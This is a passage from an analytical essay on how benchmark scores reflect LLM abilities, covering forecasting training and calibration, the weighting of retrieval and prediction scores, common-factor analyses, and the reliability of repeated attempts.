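| GLM-4.5-Air, untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| GLM-4.5-Air, trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Training improved the search slightly: every reader scored 0.011 to 0.016 better with the trained model's articles. But when both models had the same articles, the trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06, so about four fifths of the gain came from better prediction rather than better search. More than half of that advantage remained when the models had no articles, which means much of it came from a better starting estimate. The rest suggests that the trained model also got more information from the articles.

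An earlier experiment by the forecasting company Mantic supports this. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) describes how Mantic collected all the research before training gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions, so better searching could not explain any improvement. On a scale where always forecasting 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, training raised the model's score from 38.6 to 45.8. Without the research and Mantic's tools for building a forecast, training added only 3 points and the model never reached 38.6, so supplying the research and tools helped more than training the model without them.

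Training can improve calibration without more searching. Afifi and colleagues' training reduced the average difference between stated confidence and results from 0.185 to 0.128, even though the model searched less often afterwards. In a version without search, the difference still fell from 0.170 to 0.103. Better calibration did not make the model a good forecaster. Its Brier score of 0.254 was slightly better than Claude Opus 4.5's 0.256, but worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

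Training can also damage calibration without affecting accuracy. A common version of GRPO divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of rewards in its group. Suppose the evidence supports 70% and the attempts cluster closely around that figure. The rewards are then 0.7/0.3 times as spread out when the event fails to happen as when it happens, so the division gives too much weight to the cases where it happens. Ye and colleagues' formula implies that the training now aims for

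$$\frac{0.7/0.3}{0.7/0.3 + 0.3/0.7} \approx 84\%.$$

Removing the division improved the Brier score without significantly changing accuracy. A forecasting model's overconfidence may therefore come from a detail of its training method.

GLM-4.5-Air, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6 improved at forecasting without changes to their architectures, which is evidence that their architectures did not limit them to their original scores. The architectures could still impose a higher limit that nobody has reached.

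### Do the gains carry over?

Training on one set of future events often helps with others. Ye and colleagues trained a model on Polymarket questions, and its score on FutureX's two easier levels rose from 51.3% to 57.9%. Han and colleagues trained three models on yes-or-no questions only, and all three then scored higher on a daily test that included multiple-choice and numerical questions. That test ran for five days, with at most 50 questions a day. Wei and colleagues did not measure whether Milkyway's instructions from one question help with another.

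Judgement seems harder to transfer to a new subject. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested how models revise their probabilities as scientific evidence accumulates. Without special training, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%. Training with scoring rules made another model much better, but its calibration carried over to other domains while its ability to tell true claims from false ones did not. A model trained this way could state sensible levels of confidence in an unfamiliar field and still predict results there poorly.

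## What can an overall benchmark score say about a model's ability?

Aggregate scores average results over different kinds of question or different benchmarks, so they can hide a retrieval–prediction gap. Similarly, training can improve a model's calibration without making it better at telling true claims from false ones, but a single overall score would show only that the model had improved. Aggregate scores are still useful for comparing models, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others.

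### The mix of questions can decide the ranking

CryptoBench's overall score is an average over 50 questions, of which 34 are retrieval and 16 are prediction. If *R* and *P* are a model's retrieval and prediction scores and *w* is the weight on prediction, then

$$\text{overall} = (1 - w)\,R + w\,P.$$

With *w* = 0.32, GPT-5's overall score is 0.68 × 41.2 + 0.32 × 6.25 = 30.0%. Only 2 of those 30 points come from prediction.

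Models with very different abilities could get the same overall score. GPT-5's 30.0% is 45 points out of 150. A model could also earn 45 points by scoring 93.75% on prediction and zero on retrieval, or 44.1% on retrieval and zero on prediction.

The table shows how three models' overall scores change with the weight on prediction.

| Weight on prediction | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 (Web) |
|---|---|---|---|
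| 0% | 41.2% | 10.8% | 50.0% |
| 32% (as published) | 30.0% | 12.7% | 44.0% |
| 50% | 23.7% | 13.7% | 40.6% |
| 75% | 15.0% | 15.2% | 35.9% |
| 90% | 9.7% | 16.1% | 33.1% |

GPT-5 has a higher overall score than Gemini until prediction makes up more than about 74% of the weight. If Gemini had made one fewer correct prediction, that threshold would be 88%. Grok-4 (Web) leads at every weighting because it beat both models on retrieval and prediction.

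The published weights reflect how many questions of each kind were in that month's set, so they don't show that retrieval is twice as important to an analyst. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* has the opposite imbalance, with 10 test settings for knowledge and 20 for reasoning. A plain average would give reasoning two thirds of the weight, so Wang and colleagues average the two groups separately.

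The right weights for retrieval and prediction in an overall score depend on how the model will be used. A firm that wants a model to fill in a spreadsheet of trading volumes might put nearly all the weight on retrieval. A fund that already buys the data might care only about prediction. *SkillEval* (2026) points out that a plain average also depends on a test's mix of easy and hard questions.

### Why one number often works

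An average over more questions is less affected by luck. If a model gets 30% of questions right, its score has a standard error of about 11 percentage points on 16 questions and 6 on 50.

Scores on different benchmarks also tend to rise and fall together across models. Researchers measure this with principal component analysis. They first rescale each benchmark so that its scores have an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. They then find the weighted sum of the benchmarks that varies most from model to model, which is the first principal component. If every pair of *n* benchmarks has the same positive correlation *r*, this component's share of the total variance is

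$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}.$$

For twelve unrelated benchmarks the share would be 8%, apart from chance. With a correlation of 0.79 between every pair, it would be 81%.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a leaderboard run by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, as it stood on 6 July 2026. For the 96 model set-ups with scores on all twelve benchmarks, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component explained 79.4% of the variance. The second component was no larger than random data would produce.

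Other collections give similar figures. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explained 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five benchmarks. In a wider set of benchmarks, the same study found almost no correlation (0.04) between HumanEval, a coding test, and MMLU-Pro, a test of hard general knowledge. Some of the study's correlations are based on as few as five models.

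Factor analysis, a related method, separates the variation that benchmarks share from the variation specific to each one (*From Benchmarks to Skills*, 2025). Researchers disagree about how many factors there are. Zhu cites earlier studies that found one, three and eight, partly because they used different rules for when to stop adding factors. In *AI Cartography* (2026), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues tested six possible structures on more than 4,000 models. One of the best-fitting structures had a general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark, which is compatible with reporting both an overall score and a profile across benchmarks.

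Epoch AI uses the common component to combine 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, on which a model scores higher by doing well on harder benchmarks. This lets it compare an old model with a new one when no single test suits both. But equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability, an objection that *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises against all such scales. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* also found a smaller, borderline second component. Models high on it were good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and apparently at maths.

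### A common factor doesn't mean equal skills

When scores on two tests are correlated across models, the models that do well on one tend to do well on the other, but any given model may still do better on one test than on the other.

| Model | Retrieval | Prediction | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 10% | 40 points |
| B | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| C | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

The correlation between the two columns is 1, and one component explains all of the variance, even though every model has a 40-point gap between them. The analysis cannot detect a gap that is the same for every model, because its first step subtracts each benchmark's average.

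*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) found that several AI systems had much the same relative strengths and weaknesses but differed in their overall level of ability. Memory for facts was among the strongest abilities in most of them, and planning was among the weakest.

Even when the common factor is strong, a model's score on a benchmark can also differ from the one the factor predicts. If the factor explains 79.4% of the variance in a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, the typical difference is 15 × √0.206, or about 7 points. Zhu's twelve benchmarks cover subjects such as academic knowledge, coding and paid professional work, but not forecasting, so we can't use them to judge how well the common factor predicts forecasting skill.

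Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for date reduced that factor's share of the variance common to the benchmarks from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the 95% interval for the reduction includes zero. Model size has a similar effect. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such data is often just a proxy for size. A buyer choosing between two models released in the same month may therefore learn less from an overall score than these high percentages suggest.

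Zhu also tested whether separate scores add useful information by predicting a model's score on one of four benchmarks of economically valuable work from its scores on the other eleven. The plain average of those eleven scores captured most of their predictive value, explaining 77% of the variation compared with 81% for three factors. The factors had this small advantage with linear methods, but the average did better with tree-based methods, which fitted the data less well.

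### One benchmark can contain several skills

A benchmark may not measure what its name suggests. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, analysed 1,000 open models' answers to 14,042 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. They concluded that the overall score mainly measures factual retrieval rather than reasoning. Overall rankings followed accuracy on the non-science subjects more closely than accuracy on science, technology, engineering and maths. Someone choosing the 50 best models for work that needs reasoning would pick about 11 different ones if they used the overall score instead of scores on the technical subjects. However, accuracy on the technical subjects is only a rough measure of reasoning, since a chemistry question can ask for a plain fact.

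*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analyzes the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 individual questions from 16 benchmarks. Its method extends item response theory to several abilities at once. It identified two main abilities without information about each benchmark's purpose, and Ai2 named them "general reasoning" and "safety".

BBQ, a test of social bias that developers usually count as a safety benchmark, had a correlation of 0.85 with general reasoning and almost none with safety (−0.06). In one question, a grandfather and grandson try to book an Uber. A model that loses track of who did what can get the answer wrong without being prejudiced about age. Another benchmark, WildJailbreak, mixes 2,000 harmful requests with 250 harmless ones that check whether a model refuses too often. Performance on the harmless requests depended more on general reasoning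 than performance on the harmful ones.

BenchMIRT does not settle how much models recall and how much they infer. MMLU-Pro had the highest correlation with "general reasoning" (0.97), although its questions also require a lot of knowledge. If models that know more also tend to reason better, the method has little basis for separating knowledge from reasoning. Ai2 acknowledges that a different choice of benchmarks could produce different dimensions, and all the models in the analysis date from March 2025 or earlier. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) add in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data these methods were designed for.

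The plain average also has a practical advantage, because it was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on unseen questions from the same benchmark. But BenchMIRT was better at predicting whether a model would answer a particular question correctly, with 79% accuracy compared with 70% for a method based on the model's average.

Wang and colleagues tested 16 open models on 24 benchmarks and found that knowledge and reasoning scores can change separately. Within a family, larger models had reliably higher knowledge scores, but their gains in reasoning were smaller and less regular. Prompting the models to write out their steps raised reasoning scores for 14 of the 16 but knowledge scores for only nine. A single average score would have obscured these differences.

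The published profiles don't show the size of the gap between two skills, though, because the scores for each skill were rescaled so that the lowest observed became 0 and the highest became 1. A model at 0.8 for knowledge and 0.5 for reasoning is closer to the top of the field in knowledge, but it may not have answered a larger share of the knowledge questions correctly than of the reasoning questions.

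When researchers removed the right option from questions in SciQ, a set of science questions, and made "none of the above" the correct answer, all six models tested did much worse. Adding "none of the above" as a wrong option made little difference. The original scores therefore depended partly on seeing the right answer in the list. Some of the drop may also come from a bias against choosing "none of the above" rather than a lack of knowledge.

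### Some models have practised more than others

Rankings can also differ between benchmarks because some models have been better prepared for a given test than others. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, compared 61 models on 24 benchmarks before and after fine-tuning every model on the same practice questions for each benchmark.

Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings as the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Its average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks ordered an average of 24% of model pairs differently at first and 12% later. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks, and the first component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%.

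Some of the largest disagreements between benchmarks involved NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions that tests recall. Its average tau with the other benchmarks was only 0.23 before fine-tuning and 0.74 after. An unusual NQ-Open score before fine-tuning was therefore weak evidence that a model had an unusual memory, since it could also have reflected how familiar the model was with that kind of question.

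A retrieval–prediction gap could have the same cause. If a model has had practice at lookups but little at forecasting, equal practice on both might narrow its gap. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this on forecasts, and none of their models had more than 14 billion parameters. Their method also measures what a model could do after training, so someone who plans to use a model unchanged needs the original scores.

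### Right once is not right every time

Even on a single kind of question, average accuracy doesn't measure how consistent a model is. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four, an original and three close variants. Each model tried each prompt six times.

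The usual score is the chance of a right answer in one attempt. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that four attempts at a prompt, drawn from the six, would all be right. If a model gets *c* of the six right, this is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}.$$

A prompt answered correctly in five of six attempts scores 5/15, or 33%. A family's score is the product of its four prompt scores. A model that failed only one attempt across the four prompts would therefore have a single-attempt accuracy of 96% but a family score of 33%.

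The table compares the two measures. Its last column shows what the family score would be if every attempt had the same independent chance of success.

| Model | One attempt right | All 16 attempts in a family right | Expected if failures were spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |
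| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83.8% | 44.7% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 0.2% |

Opus 5.5 trailed Astra by less than 7 points on single attempts but by 29 points on families. The actual family scores are much higher than those in the last column because failures cluster on certain prompts. On average, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and the rest came from prompts it sometimes got right.

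These rates don't apply to easy tasks in general, because the researchers kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail, and 73% of the wrong answers were errors in reading images. People answered 90.8% of the original prompts correctly. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) similarly reports that nearly tied models differ in reliability when researchers reword a request. For forecasts, repeating the question would show how much a model's stated probability varies between attempts.

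### What would justify a claim about ability?

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its users say it measures. Kearns observes that users want to know whether a model can do maths and don't really care about its score on a particular maths benchmark. Zhu cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% came with any evidence of construct validity.

CryptoBench shows why such evidence matters. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that had to forecast the top three trending tokens on the website gmgn.ai. It named the wrong tokens and cited data from a different site. They classify this as a prediction failure, but the agent had also failed to use the right source. Another agent correctly found the monthly returns of Bitcoin and Solana, then said they were equal. This is clearer evidence of a reasoning error, because the agent had both figures.

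A claim that a model can find facts must specify whether it finds them in its weights, on the web or in a supplied document. Researchers can check that a model is using a document by changing a fact in it and seeing whether the answer changes too. The questions should also resemble the ones users will ask. GPT-5's 58.8% on simple retrieval comes from 17 questions, so its 95% interval runs from about 35% to 82% if we assume the widest possible spread of marks. This is evidence that GPT-5 could often find single crypto figures in late 2025, but not that it would find facts in medical records.

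To claim that a model can analyse, researchers need tasks whose answers it cannot copy. They should supply the facts, use new cases, and check that the model still succeeds when the right answer is missing from the options. The claim would be stronger if several tests of analysis agreed, and if those tests predicted performance on real analytical work better than a retrieval score does. If Paquin and Jain are right about what MMLU measures, a high score on it isn't enough. A well-written report isn't enough either, because a judge may reward clear writing even when the conclusion is wrong.

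The claim that a model cannot reason needs the most evidence, because failure at one type of reasoning doesn't rule out success at another. The model would have to fail at several kinds of reasoning with all the facts supplied, on questions that other models or people can answer. Evaluators would have to count refusals separately and allow enough reasoning effort, since Gemini 3.6 Flash's family score in *Humanity's First Exam* was 8.0% with almost no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort. They would also have to give the model several attempts. In almost every family, each of the 18 models got at least one of 16 attempts right, so most of their failures there show inconsistency rather than a complete lack of ability. GPT-5's score on CryptoBench's 16 predictions is far too little evidence to show that it cannot reason.

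Separate scores can also mislead. Splitting a test into parts leaves fewer questions in each, so chance has more effect. CryptoBench gives four scores for each of ten models. Even if none of those 40 scores were unusual, about two would look unusual at the 5% level. A claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro specialises in prediction would rest on about one question, which is too little evidence. Calling GPT-5 unable to analyse would understate its ability if it had refused to forecast or couldn't open the data pages. Differences in difficulty between the parts can also distort the pattern of a model's scores.

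### What a report of a gap should contain

The review that Zhu cites found that only 16.0% of benchmarks give uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. To interpret a retrieval–prediction gap, readers need the number of questions, an uncertainty interval, and enough detail to judge what else could have caused the gap. The table gives this information for GPT-5's direct test in the third version of CryptoBench.

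| Item | GPT-5 on CryptoBench |
|---|---|
| Model and date | GPT-5, on questions for 12 October to 11 November 2025; exact version not given |
| Access and tools | Through OpenRouter; search settings and reasoning effort not given |
| Questions | 34 retrieval and 16 prediction |
| Points earned | 42 of 102 on retrieval and 3 of 48 on prediction |
| Gap | 35 points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 56 |
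| Difficulty mix | 17 of 34 retrieval questions and 6 of 16 predictions labelled simple |
| Gap with the same mix | 30.5 points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 49 |
| Marking | A language model awarded 0 to 3 points per answer |
| Baselines | Grok-4 (Web) earned 31% on the same predictions; no scores for people or for guessing |
| Refusals | Scored as zero; number not given |
| Repeat attempts | None reported |

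The counts and intervals in this table had to be calculated from the published percentages. The number of refusals and the search settings can't be recovered this way, and either could change the explanation for the gap. Publishing each answer with its mark would let readers count the refusals and reweight the overall score to suit their work.
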